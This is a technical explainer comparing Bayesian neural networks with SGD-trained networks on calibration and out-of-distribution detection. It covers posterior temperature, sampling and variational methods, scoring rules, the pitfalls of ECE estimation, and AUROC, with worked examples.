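# Calibration and out-of-distribution detection in Bayesian neural networks and SGD-trained networks

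## What is compared: one trained network and an average over many

A neural network classifier takes an input and outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list. For a photograph of a cat, it might output 0.90 for "cat", 0.07 for "dog" and small probabilities for the other classes. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match how often the classifier is correct. Among all photographs with a top probability of 0.90, about 90% should belong to the top class. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means identifying inputs that come from a different source than the training data, such as a photograph of a house number given to an animal classifier. No class on the list is correct for such an input, so a warning is more useful to the user than a prediction.

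Both matter because people act on the output. A doctor with a calibrated classifier can send every scan with confidence below 0.80 to a colleague, but this rule is useless if the classifier's confidence is 0.99 for nearly every scan. Izmailov (2023), in *Deconstructing Models and Methods in Deep Learning*, argues for studying the subject because mistakes in real decisions can have serious consequences and neural networks often give inaccurate estimates of their uncertainty. The usual error is overconfidence. According to Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, an image classifier's top probability is typically well above the rate at which the top class is correct. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, a survey by Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), describes an extreme case from Hein and colleagues (2019) involving networks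 built from rectified linear units, a very common design. When a training image is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it soon looks nothing like the training data, yet the network's confidence can climb towards certainty.

One proposed remedy is the Bayesian neural network (BNN). A standard network has a single setting of its weights, the numbers (often millions) that turn input into output. A BNN has a probability distribution over weight settings, and it predicts by averaging the outputs from many of them.

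### The search for one setting

Write w for all the weights together, D for the training data (n images xᵢ with labels yᵢ), and p(y | x, w) for the probability that a network with weights w gives to label y on image x. Standard training looks for a w that makes this loss small:

L(w) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) + λ‖w‖²

The sum is small when the network gives high probability to the correct labels. The term λ‖w‖², called weight decay, penalizes large weights.

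Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) starts from random weights. At each step it takes a small random batch of training images, computes the direction in which the loss on that batch falls fastest, and moves the weights a short distance in that direction, with the learning rate controlling how far. After many passes through the data, SGD produces a single set of weights ŵ, and every prediction is p(y | x, ŵ).

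Weight decay has a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose that, before any data arrive, each weight follows an independent Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance σ². This distribution, called the prior, has log density −‖w‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant. Adding it to the log probability of the labels and dividing by −n gives the loss above, with λ = 1/(2nσ²). On CIFAR-10, a benchmark with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, a prior variance of 0.1 corresponds to λ = 0.0001. Because λ depends on n, a fixed λ corresponds to a narrower prior on a larger dataset. SGD with weight decay therefore searches for the single most probable weight setting given the data and the prior, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) setting. Arbel and colleagues point out that the result is still not Bayesian, because a single setting leaves out the averaging.

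### The posterior and the model average

Bayes' rule, applied to weights, reads

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w)

Here p(w) is the prior, and the likelihood p(D | w) is the product of the probabilities that the network with weights w assigns to the training labels. The posterior p(w | D), the distribution over weights given the data, is the prior times the likelihood, divided by a constant so that it integrates to one. That constant is the integral of p(D | w) p(w) over all possible weights, which nobody can compute for a neural network. Sampling methods don't need it because they use only the gradient of the log posterior, which doesn't depend on the constant.

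To predict the label of a new image x, a BNN weights each setting's prediction by its posterior probability. The result is the Bayesian model average:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw ≈ (1/M) Σₘ p(y | x, wₘ)

The integral has no closed form either, so in practice one draws M weight settings w₁, …, w_M from the posterior and averages their predictions. Suppose four sampled networks give "cat" the probabilities 0.98, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.27, for a model average of 0.70. An SGD run that ended near the first setting would give 0.98. On an easy photograph, all four networks might give about 0.98, and the average would then be about 0.98 too. Averaging the weights instead of the predictions would only yield another single network.

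Wilson and Izmailov describe standard training as a very crude version of the same calculation, with all of the posterior's mass placed on the single point ŵ. This loses almost nothing if the data determine the weights closely, or if all plausible settings compute nearly the same function. They argue for BNNs on the grounds that the data leave a modern network's weights far from determined, so many settings fit the training images well but give different answers on new ones. A thousand settings that compute the same function are no more useful than one, so the number of samples is a poor measure of an average's quality.

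The textbook argument for averaging is that Bayesian inference combined with decision theory is optimal if the prior and the likelihood correctly describe how the data arose, so any change to the posterior should do harm. Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, recalls this argument before questioning whether the usual likelihood is correct. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, add that for several models statisticians have shown the average to beat single-setting estimates even when the model is wrong, and that averages of separately trained deep networks do well in practice. They then use experiments to dispute the conclusion that the average should be better.

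The condition is hard to justify, because a Gaussian prior on each weight is chosen for convenience. Individual weights have no meaning that an expert could hold beliefs about, and predictions depend on the distribution over functions that the prior and the network's architecture produce together. Averaging also assumes that exactly one weight setting is right and that we average only because we cannot yet tell which, a point Wilson and Izmailov take from the statistician Thomas Minka. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on one setting, so the model average can get worse if the truth is a combination of several.

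### Posterior temperature

Researchers often alter the posterior by a number T, the posterior temperature. They do so in two ways. One raises the whole posterior to the power 1/T:

p(w | D, T) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T)

The other raises only the likelihood and leaves the prior alone:

p(w | D, T) ∝ p(D | w)^(1/T) p(w)

At T = 1, both reduce to Bayes' rule. A T below 1 ("cold") sharpens the distribution, and a T above 1 ("warm") flattens it. At T = 1/10, each training image counts ten times in the likelihood, so the posterior is narrower than the evidence warrants. Much of the literature on T stems from the cold posterior effect, the finding that a BNN sometimes predicts better at T below 1 than at T = 1.

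For a Gaussian prior, the two definitions differ only in the prior variance, as Aitchison shows. Raising a Gaussian density with variance σ² to the power 1/T gives a Gaussian with variance Tσ². Tempering the whole posterior at T = 0.01 with prior variance 1 is therefore the same as tempering only the likelihood at T = 0.01 with prior variance 0.01. Researchers who tune σ² separately at each temperature can reach the same posteriors with either definition, but if they hold σ² fixed while lowering T, the posteriors differ. As T goes to zero, tempering the whole posterior leaves the MAP setting, which includes the effect of weight decay, while tempering only the likelihood leaves the settings that fit the training labels best, and the prior matters only for choosing among settings that fit equally well.

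Papers use the terms "cold" and "tempered" inconsistently. Aitchison and *The fine print on tempered posteriors* (2023) use "cold" for the whole-posterior form and "tempered" for the likelihood-only form, whereas *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024) calls the whole-posterior form "tempered". Wenzel and colleagues temper the whole posterior. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) do too, in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, whose near-exact sampling is the main counterpart to Wenzel and colleagues' study. Temperature scaling is a different method that divides a trained network's outputs by one number fitted on held-out data and leaves the weights unchanged.

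### One update rule for both

The two kinds of network look like products of different machinery, but a single update rule connects them. Define the energy of a weight setting as its negative log posterior, up to a constant:

U(w) = −log p(D | w) − log p(w)

The whole-posterior form at temperature T is then proportional to exp(−U(w)/T). To sample from it, repeat the Langevin step, which takes its name from a physicist's equation for particles jostled by heat:

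w ← w − ε∇U(w) + √(2εT) ξ

Here ε is the step size, ∇U is the gradient of the energy, and ξ is a vector of standard Gaussian noise drawn anew at each step. The added noise has variance 2εT in each weight. The gradient moves the weights towards low energy, and the noise pushes them away. If ε is small and the run is long enough, the share of time the weights spend in any region approaches that region's posterior probability. Weights saved at wide intervals can then serve as the samples w₁, …, w_M.

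A case with one weight can be worked out by hand. Let the posterior at T = 1 be a Gaussian with mean zero and variance s², so that U(w) = w²/(2s²). Under repeated Langevin steps the variance of w settles at

Ts² / (1 − ε/(2s²))

For small ε this is Ts², the correct variance for the tempered posterior. When ε is a tenth of s², the variance is about 5 per cent too large. This excess is the discretisation error, which comes from taking finite steps.

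At T = 0 the noise term vanishes, and the update w ← w − ε∇U(w) is plain gradient descent. Since U is n times the loss L, up to a constant, this is gradient descent on L, as in standard training, with learning rate nε. Computing the gradient on random batches turns it into SGD. Wenzel and colleagues use a version of the Langevin step with momentum, in which each update carries over part of the last one. They show that at T = 0, with a constant step size and no rescaling of the weights' directions, their sampler is identical to the SGD-with-momentum routine in the software library TensorFlow, so the sampler and the baseline can share almost all their code. *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks* (2022), which applies the momentum-free step to small networks, reports that sampling took 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps before the distribution of the weights settled.

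The random choice of batches adds noise to SGD. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), for SGD to sample from a posterior, this noise must be equally strong in all directions and must not change as the weights move. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives a similar result under simplifying assumptions about the noise, with a temperature that rises with the learning rate and falls with the batch size. These are strong conditions for a network in which some weights affect a few images and others affect all of them. Even where they hold, an SGD-trained network keeps only the last setting of the weights, so its predictions come from that one setting rather than an average over many.

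### How people approximate the posterior

For networks of realistic size, the posterior has to be approximated. The most accurate method is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which draws exact posterior samples in the limit of a long run but takes too much computation for everyday use. Three methods that need less computation recur throughout the literature.

*Stochastic-gradient MCMC* uses the Langevin step, or a relative of it, but saves computation by taking gradients from small batches instead of the full dataset. MCMC stands for Markov chain Monte Carlo, which means sampling by a long random walk. *Adaptive Stepsizing for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which Welling and Teh proposed in 2011, as the most commonly used method of the family. *Adversarial Distillation of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*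 (2018) gives their update as half a gradient step plus noise of variance ε, which is the rule above at T = 1 with the step size halved. Welling and Teh also shrink the step size over time, so that a run begins as optimisation and turns into sampling. Izmailov and colleagues call stochastic-gradient methods fundamentally biased for two reasons. Small batches add noise to the intended noise, which distorts the distribution, and the methods mostly leave out the accept-or-reject test that classical samplers use to remove the error of finite steps. Wenzel and colleagues try to limit the distortion with a step size that falls and rises in cycles. They save one setting at the end of each cycle, when the steps are smallest and the simulation is most accurate.

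*Mean-field variational inference* gives up on sampling the posterior and fits a simple stand-in q to it: an independent Gaussian for every weight, each with its own mean and variance. Training adjusts the means and variances to make this quantity as large as possible:

E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ p(w))

The expectation is the average log likelihood over weights drawn from q. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the prior. Maximising the difference is equivalent to minimising the divergence of q from the true posterior. Ordinary gradient methods can do this, but the number of trainable parameters doubles, and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports significant overhead in both training and prediction. The method's main weakness is that it treats the weights as independent. If the data fix only the sum of two weights, for example,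 the posterior is a long diagonal ridge. Two independent Gaussians can cover only a short stretch of it, so the fitted q is too narrow. The fitted q also tends to settle around one of the posterior's many peaks. Users often multiply the KL term by a factor below 1, which amounts to tempering the likelihood with T equal to that factor. Wenzel and colleagues found published values from 1/2 down to 0.00001, so a result labelled "variational" may well not refer to T = 1.

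Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced *deep ensembles* in 2017. The method trains the same architecture several times by SGD, each time from a different random start, and averages the predicted probabilities. Many researchers class it as a non-Bayesian competitor. Wilson and Izmailov argue that it approximates the Bayesian model average, often better than methods with "Bayesian" in their name, because separate runs end in separate basins of low loss and so yield different functions. They test this on a one-dimensional regression problem small enough for 200 HMC chains to approximate the true model average closely. An ensemble of 50 networks came close to the HMC result, while variational inference was badly overconfident in the gaps between data points, even with more samples. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) also links ensembles to Bayesian inference by treating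 the deep ensemble as a cold posterior at T = 0. However, the method does not ensure that runs reach each basin in proportion to its posterior probability, and it represents each basin it reaches by a single point, so whether its predictions are approximately Bayesian has to be checked case by case.

The choice between these methods used to depend on how much computation they needed. *Position* (2026), which argues for a return to sampling, notes that samplers often got stuck in regions of low probability and that many needed the full dataset at every step. The difference in computation may be shrinking, at least for small models. In *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026), stochastic-gradient sampling on CIFAR-10 took only 25 per cent more computation than training a deep ensemble, but the network had just 76,106 weights, which is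 tiny by current standards.

### Kinds of uncertainty, kinds of unfamiliar input

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome. Some photographs are so small and blurred that careful people split evenly between "cat" and "dog", and more training images would not change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model. Suppose every cat in the training data sits indoors and every dog stands on grass. Weight settings that rely on the animal's shape fit these data as well as settings that rely on the background. The two give opposite answers for a photograph of a cat in a meadow. More data that included outdoor cats would resolve this uncertainty.

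A single probability cannot distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. If four sampled networks all give "cat" a probability of 0.5, the uncertainty is aleatoric. If two give 0.99 and two give 0.01, the uncertainty is epistemic, though the average is still 0.5. A BNN retains this spread between samples, which a single SGD-trained network lacks. Wilson and Izmailov argue that the fundamental reason standard networks are overconfident is that training picks one of many models consistent with the data and discards the uncertainty about which is right.

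Epistemic uncertainty should grow on inputs unlike the training data, and researchers test this with two kinds of input that are easy to confuse. Corrupted inputs are damaged images of the same classes. Wilson and Izmailov apply a standard set of 16 corruptions, such as Gaussian blur, to CIFAR-10, each at five levels of severity. A blurred truck is still a truck, so researchers can still measure accuracy and calibration, and a good model's confidence should fall about as fast as its accuracy. OOD inputs, in the narrower sense, come from other classes or another source. A house number belongs to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so no answer is correct, and researchers can measure only whether the model's uncertainty separates such images from familiar ones.

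Usage also varies here, and Arbel and colleagues count corrupted images as out-of-domain data. Corrupted images and OOD inputs are worth keeping apart because success on one does not carry over to the other. Izmailov and colleagues found that their BNNs were good at detecting OOD inputs but surprisingly poor at classifying corrupted ones.

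## How log-likelihood, calibration error and detection scores are computed

An SGD-trained network outputs one probability per class. A BNN does too, after averaging the predictions of its sampled networks, so the same formulas can score both. Test log-likelihood and expected calibration error (ECE) require labeled test images. Detection scores require only a set of in-distribution inputs and a set of OOD inputs.

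### Log-likelihood

For N test images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, the test log-likelihood is

LL = (1/N) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

with natural logarithms. The best possible value is zero, for a network that gives every correct label a probability of 1. Many papers report the same number with the sign reversed, as negative log-likelihood (NLL), where lower is better. Only the probability of the correct class counts. A probability of 0.9 contributes −0.105 to the sum, 0.5 contributes −0.693 and 0.01 contributes −4.605. There is no lower limit, so a few confident errors can dominate the average.

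For a BNN, p is the model average, and the logarithm is taken after averaging. In the earlier example, four sampled networks gave "cat" an average probability of 0.70, which scores −0.357 if the photograph shows a cat. The four networks' individual scores average −0.473. The logarithm of an average is never lower than the average of the logarithms, so on every image the averaged prediction scores at least as high as the networks' average score. This is true of any collection of networks, whether or not they come from a posterior.

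Log-likelihood belongs to a family of measures called proper scoring rules. The standard reference is Gneiting and Raftery (2007), *Strictly proper scoring rules, prediction, and estimation*, which first circulated as a technical report in 2005. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who believes the probability of an event is q cannot expect a better score by stating anything other than q. It is strictly proper if every other statement has a worse expected score. For an event with two outcomes, the expected log score of stating p is

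q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)

If an event has probability q and a model assigns it probability p, the expected log-likelihood is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its derivative with respect to p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero when p = q, so the model scores best on average by predicting the true probability. If q is 0.80, predicting 0.80 gives an expected log-likelihood of −0.500, and predicting 0.99 gives −0.929.

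A score is strictly proper if its expected value is highest only when the forecast probability p equals the true probability q. Some natural-looking scores lack this property. One is the probability assigned to the correct outcome, without the logarithm. With q = 0.80, its expected value is 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, which is highest at p = 1, so a forecaster would do best by claiming certainty. Gneiting and Raftery describe this linear score as intuitively appealing but improper. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper. When q = 0.80, every p above 0.5 leads to the same prediction and the same expected accuracy, so a forecaster does no better by reporting 0.80 than 0.99.

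The Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened, is also strictly proper. Unlike log-likelihood, it limits how much a single error can affect the score. The logarithmic score has the advantage that it depends only on the probability given to what happened. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1979 result of Bernardo for forecasts of continuous quantities, which shows that under regularity conditions every proper score with this property is the logarithm up to a scale factor and a term that the forecaster cannot influence. They add that scores are directly comparable only on the same set of cases. We therefore cannot judge which network is better from a log-likelihood of −0.2 on CIFAR-10 and one of −0.8 on a dataset with a hundred classes, since one task may be harder.

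### Calibration and sharpness in ten cases

Log-likelihood depends on both a model's accuracy and its confidence, which is the probability it gives to the class it chooses. For example, three models might each classify the same ten photographs as cat or dog and get eight right, differing only in their confidence.

| Model | Confidence | Log-likelihood | Brier score (lower is better) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
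| A | 0.99 on all ten | −0.929 | 0.196 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.80 on all ten | −0.500 | 0.160 | 0 |
| C | 0.98 on five, all correct; 0.62 on five, three correct | −0.347 | 0.120 | 0.02 |

The Brier score here is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for an error. Model C has the best log-likelihood and Brier score, while model B has the best ECE.

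A decomposition that Bröcker proved for every proper score in 2009, and that Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, use to build a new estimator, explains the disagreement. Let c be the actual class frequencies among all inputs that receive the same prediction p. For log-likelihood,

−E[log p(y | x)] = E[KL(c ‖ p)] + E[H(c)]

KL(c ‖ p) = Σₖ cₖ log(cₖ/pₖ) is zero only if the stated probabilities p equal the actual frequencies c, so its average is a calibration error. The entropy H(c) = −Σₖ cₖ log cₖ is zero when the outcome is certain and largest when all classes are equally likely. Its average is low if the model sorts inputs into groups whose outcomes are nearly certain.

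If the ten photographs are the whole population, miscalibration adds 0.429 to Model A's log loss and entropy adds 0.500. Model B has no miscalibration term but the same entropy term, because it also puts all ten cases in one group with eight successes. For Model C, miscalibration adds 0.0105 and entropy adds 0.3365. Model C separates five cases in which it is always right from the other five, which contain all the remaining uncertainty. This separation lowers the entropy term by far more than the slight miscalibration adds.

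Gneiting and Raftery describe the aim of forecasting as maximizing sharpness subject to calibration. Sharpness is how concentrated the stated probabilities are, and it depends only on the forecasts. Model A is the sharpest of the three, but its confidence is unfounded. The entropy term measures how sharp the forecasts would be after recalibration, which is closer to what a user wants.

Temperature scaling makes such a correction with one fitted number. With two classes, it divides the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by that number. Dividing model A's log-odds by 3.3 changes every 0.99 into 0.80, so A becomes B and its log-likelihood rises from −0.929 to −0.500. No function of A's output can produce model C, because A gives the same output for all ten photographs. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found temperature scaling surprisingly effective on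 most of their datasets. When a BNN has a better log-likelihood than an SGD-trained network, the log-likelihood alone therefore does not show whether the BNN is better at telling easy cases from hard ones or has an advantage that temperature scaling would erase.

### Expected calibration error

Let Z be the confidence on a random test input. Among all inputs with the same Z, some fraction receives a correct prediction. The exact ECE is the average distance between the two:

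ECE = E[ | P(correct | Z) − Z | ]

A test set is finite, and a network's confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, so hardly any two images share exactly the same confidence. The usual estimate groups nearby values into bins. If bin b holds n_b of the N test images, with accuracy acc(b) and average confidence conf(b), then

ECE ≈ Σ_b (n_b/N) | acc(b) − conf(b) |

Model A has one occupied bin, with accuracy 0.80 and confidence 0.99, so its ECE is 0.19. Model C has two occupied bins, each with half the cases. The first has accuracy 1.00 and confidence 0.98, and the second has accuracy 0.60 and confidence 0.62, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.02.

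Model B has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is 0.80 on all ten cases, including its two errors. A doctor who refers every case with confidence below 0.80 to a colleague would refer none of B's cases and miss both errors. With model C, the same rule would refer five cases, including both errors. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives an extreme example, in which a classifier outputs 0.5 for every image in a dataset of half cats and half dogs. This classifier is calibrated but not very useful.

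*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) proves that replacing all of a model's outputs with their average never increases the error measured by ECE or the other calibration measures known before the paper's own, whatever the labels are. Model B is model C with its ten confidences replaced by their average, 0.80. A researcher who chose between models by ECE alone would therefore always have a reason to discard information.

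Hartline and colleagues propose a replacement, the averaged two-bin calibration error. It cuts the range from 0 to 1 in two, adds up the differences between prediction and outcome on each side, squares the two sums, and averages over all possible cuts. Its expected value over random samples is lowest only for the true probabilities, so a forecaster has no incentive to misstate them. Because it still measures only calibration, it shrinks towards zero for any calibrated model as the test set grows. With enough data, it would therefore distinguish a perfectly calibrated version of model C from model B no better than ECE does.

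### Why ECE is hard to estimate

ECE depends on how the researcher computes it, including the choice of bins. If one wide bin holds all ten of model C's cases, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.80, and the ECE falls from 0.02 to zero. Model C is slightly underconfident on the easy five cases and slightly overconfident on the hard five, and the two gaps cancel in a shared bin. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) lists hidden miscalibration of this kind and sampling error as the two ways a binned estimate goes wrong.

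Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, binning can only lower the measured calibration error. They also prove that for any set of bins and any model whose output varies continuously over the whole range, there is a data distribution for which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. They then recalibrated a standard image classifier, VGG16, on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in a thousand classes, and measured its error on 25,000 held-out images with different numbers of bins. The measured error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins. Their main measure is the square root of the average squared gap, but they found the same pattern with the absolute gaps used in the formula above.

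More bins bring the opposite problem, an overestimated ECE, because each bin holds fewer images. A model that has an 80 per cent chance of being right on every image and always outputs 0.80 has a true ECE of zero. In a sample of ten images, it gets exactly eight right only 30 per cent of the time, and its measured ECE averages 0.097 over many such samples. The formula takes absolute values, so samples with more than eight right don't cancel out those with fewer. With 1,000 images in the bin, the average falls to about 0.010.

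Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, studied this bias by simulation. They generated confidences that resembled the output of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, drew labels so that the simulated model was perfectly calibrated, and computed ECE with the usual 15 bins of equal width. Samples of 200 images gave systematically large errors. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, which complicates comparisons between methods reported to be well calibrated. A test set of 10,000 images reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. If the images fall equally into 15 bins and the accuracy in each is near 0.9, a perfectly calibrated network has an average ECE of about 0.009. Networks on CIFAR-10 are usually more accurate than this, so their noise is smaller, but a difference of a few thousandths between two low ECEs is still weak evidence of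 better calibration.

Wide bins and small samples bias binned ECE in opposite directions. Roelofs and colleagues found that binned ECE can therefore be too high or too low, and that the best number of bins grows with the sample size. They recommend bins with equal numbers of images over bins of equal width. Equal-width bins work poorly for neural networks because, as Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) observe in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, most confidences are near 1, so one or two bins usually determine most of the ECE.

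ECE also ignores every class except the top one. Suppose a network outputs 0.6 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.1 for "horse" on a thousand photographs, and 600 of them show cats. The ECE is zero if the other 400 show 300 dogs and 100 horses, as predicted, but it is also zero if all 400 show horses. Log-likelihood differs between the two cases because it uses the probability of whichever class is correct. Ignoring the other classes matters when a physician needs to know how likely the second or third diagnosis is.

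Nixon and colleagues measured how much the omission can change a result. They recalibrated a network on ImageNet with histogram binning, a method that replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed in its bin on separate data. Standard ECE fell from 0.067 to 0.015, but the error computed separately for each class and then averaged fell only from 0.224 to 0.181. Histogram binning adjusts almost exactly the quantity that ECE measures, so ECE overstates its success. They also ranked ten models per dataset by many variants of calibration error and checked how well the rankings agreed. The average rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, was between 0.43 and 0.62 on CIFAR-10 and between 0.11 and 0.35 on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Two reasonable definitions of calibration error can therefore rank the same models differently, and a paper's ECE is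 hard to interpret without its binning scheme.

### Better estimators

Kumar and colleagues use a debiased estimator from meteorology that, for each bin, subtracts an estimate of how much of the squared gap comes from sampling alone. The number of test images it needs grows with the square root of the number of bins, whereas the plain estimate needs a number proportional to the number of bins. Roelofs and colleagues add a method for choosing the number of bins. A network's accuracy should not fall as its confidence rises, so they add bins for as long as accuracy does not fall from one bin to the next. In ten cases, they used their estimator to choose among three recalibration methods. The choice matched the one based on their best reconstruction of the true error seven times, compared with three times for standard ECE. They found the debiased estimator better for models that are already well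 calibrated and their own better for models that are not.

No estimator of calibration error can be reliable for every possible model. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, restate a proof of this for the squared version of ECE. If a model's outputs cover an interval around 0.5, then for every estimator there is some data distribution on which the estimator's average value is wrong by at least 0.125, however large the test set. This is because each confidence value occurs about once, so labels that look like fair coin flips at every confidence near 0.5 could also come from a true frequency that jumps between 0 and 1 from one value to the next. Any usable estimate requires assuming that the true frequency changes gradually with confidence.

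Their own estimator uses this assumption without bins. It sorts the n test cases by predicted probability, writes Zᵢ for the prediction and Yᵢ for the outcome (1 or 0) of the i-th case in that order, and computes

(1/n) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − Zᵢ)(Yᵢ₊₁ − Zᵢ₊₁)

Each difference Y − Z is the model's true calibration gap plus random noise. Squaring a single difference would keep the noise, so even a perfectly calibrated prediction of 0.80 would give an average square of 0.16. Neighbours in the sorted list have nearly the same gap but independent noise, so the noise averages out of their product and leaves the squared gap. Chatterjee and Barber prove that the estimate's expected value never exceeds the true squared error and falls only slightly below it unless the gap fluctuates wildly. Their guarantee for a single test set is loose. With 10,000 cases, the estimate is within 0.031 of its expected value in at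 least 95 per cent of samples, and a squared error of 0.031 corresponds to a confidence gap of about 0.17. Typical errors should be much smaller, although the theorem does not establish this.

Berta and colleagues estimate calibration error by measuring how much recalibration improves a suitable loss. They divide the test data into five parts, fit a correction to the model's outputs on four, and measure the improvement on the fifth. A calibrated model has nothing to correct, and because the correction is tested on data not used to fit it, noise can't make such a model look miscalibrated on average. An imperfect correction only makes the estimate too low. They checked the method on 344 classifiers of tabular data, drawing new labels so that they knew the true error. On two-class problems, most estimators that reuse the test data, as ordinary ECE does, were too high in 69 to 98 per cent of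 trials. The new estimator typically recovered 84 per cent of the true error on two-class problems and 72 per cent on problems with more classes.

The new estimator was clearly the most accurate with more than two classes, but with two it was statistically tied with ECE on 15 equal-sized bins. Estimators that reuse the test data were better at ranking models by their absolute error. The test also relied on a second fitted model to supply the "true" frequencies, and none of the classifiers was the kind of image network that BNN studies use.

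Another option is to measure the cutoff calibration error, which *A Ranking Approach* attributes to Rossellini and colleagues (2025). It is defined over intervals of predicted probability rather than single values. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) notes that its estimation error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size.

Researchers have begun to move away from ECE as the main metric. *Calibration in One Go* (Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera, 2026) follows recent recommendations and reports accuracy, NLL and the Brier score in its main comparisons, with ECE in an appendix under several choices of bins. The main BNN experiments of 2020 and 2021 predate most of these repairs, so small differences in their ECE deserve more caution than equally consistent differences in log-likelihood.

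### Scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs

An OOD input has no correct label on the list, so neither log-likelihood nor ECE applies. Researchers instead turn the network's output into a single number that should be higher for unfamiliar inputs. Let p̄ be the averaged prediction of M sampled networks p₁, …, p_M, and let H be the entropy. Three choices are usual:

- Highest class probability: maxₖ p̄ₖ, with a low value counting as suspicious.
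- Predictive entropy: H(p̄) = −Σₖ p̄ₖ log p̄ₖ, with a high value counting as suspicious.
- Mutual information: H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ), the entropy of the average minus the average entropy, again with a high value counting as suspicious.

The highest probability and the entropy always rank inputs in the same order when there are two classes, but they can rank them differently when there are more. Suppose a ten-class network gives one image a probability of 0.50 for each of two classes, and gives another image 0.60 for one class and 0.05 for each of eight others. The first image is rated more likely to be out-of-distribution by highest probability (0.50 against 0.60), but the second is rated more likely by entropy (1.50 against 0.69), because its remaining probability is spread over eight classes.

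Mutual information measures disagreement between the sampled networks, so it distinguishes the two cases in which the average probability is 0.5. When four networks all give "cat" 0.5, the mutual information is zero, because the average prediction and each network's prediction have the same entropy, 0.693. When two give 0.99 and two give 0.01, each network's prediction has an entropy of only 0.056, so the mutual information is 0.693 − 0.056 = 0.637. Mutual information is how much one would expect to learn about the label by finding out which weight setting is right, so it is the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty. The average entropy of the networks' predictions is the usual measure of aleatoric uncertainty. A single SGD-trained network has M = 1, so its mutual information is zero for every input and useless for detection. A deep ensemble has several networks and can use all three scores.

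### AUROC

Researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to judge a detection score without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs that a detector flags against the share of in-distribution inputs it wrongly flags, as the threshold varies. The area equals the share of pairs of one OOD and one in-distribution input in which the OOD input's score is more indicative of OOD data, with ties counted as half.

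If a network assigns confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70 to three familiar inputs, and 0.80 and 0.60 to two OOD inputs, there are 3 × 2 = 6 pairs of one familiar and one OOD input. A pair is correct when the familiar input has the higher confidence. The familiar inputs at 0.95 and 0.90 have higher confidence than both OOD inputs, which gives four correct pairs. The familiar input at 0.70 has higher confidence only than the OOD input at 0.60, which gives a fifth. The AUROC is the fraction of correct pairs, 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and a random one averages 0.5.

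The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose we replace each confidence z with 0.99 + 0.01z, so that the familiar inputs have 0.9995, 0.9990 and 0.9970 and the OOD inputs have 0.9980 and 0.9960. Every input, including the OOD house numbers, now has a confidence above 0.99, but the order is unchanged and the AUROC is still 5/6. A badly calibrated network can therefore be a good detector if users set the threshold from data and don't read the outputs as probabilities.

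Conversely, a well-calibrated network can be poor at detection. If a network gives 0.80 for every input and is right on 80 per cent of familiar images, it is well calibrated on those images, but every pair of a familiar and an unfamiliar input is tied, so its AUROC is 0.5. The same method of counting pairs can measure how well confidence separates a model's errors from its successes. In the ten-case example, models A and B both score 0.5. Model C has 8 × 2 = 16 pairs of a success and an error. Ten are in the right order and six are ties, which count half, so its score is 13/16, or 0.81.

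Temperature scaling preserves the order of images by confidence when there are two classes. With more classes, it preserves the order of the classes within each image but can reorder the images. In the ten-class example above, the image with 0.60 on its top class starts with higher confidence than the evenly split image, which has 0.50. Dividing the network's pre-normalization outputs by 2 lowers the 0.60 to 0.30 but leaves the 0.50 unchanged. If one image is familiar and the other is OOD, this reversal changes whether the pair is ranked correctly. Temperature scaling can therefore change an SGD-trained network's AUROC even though its predicted classes and accuracy stay the same.

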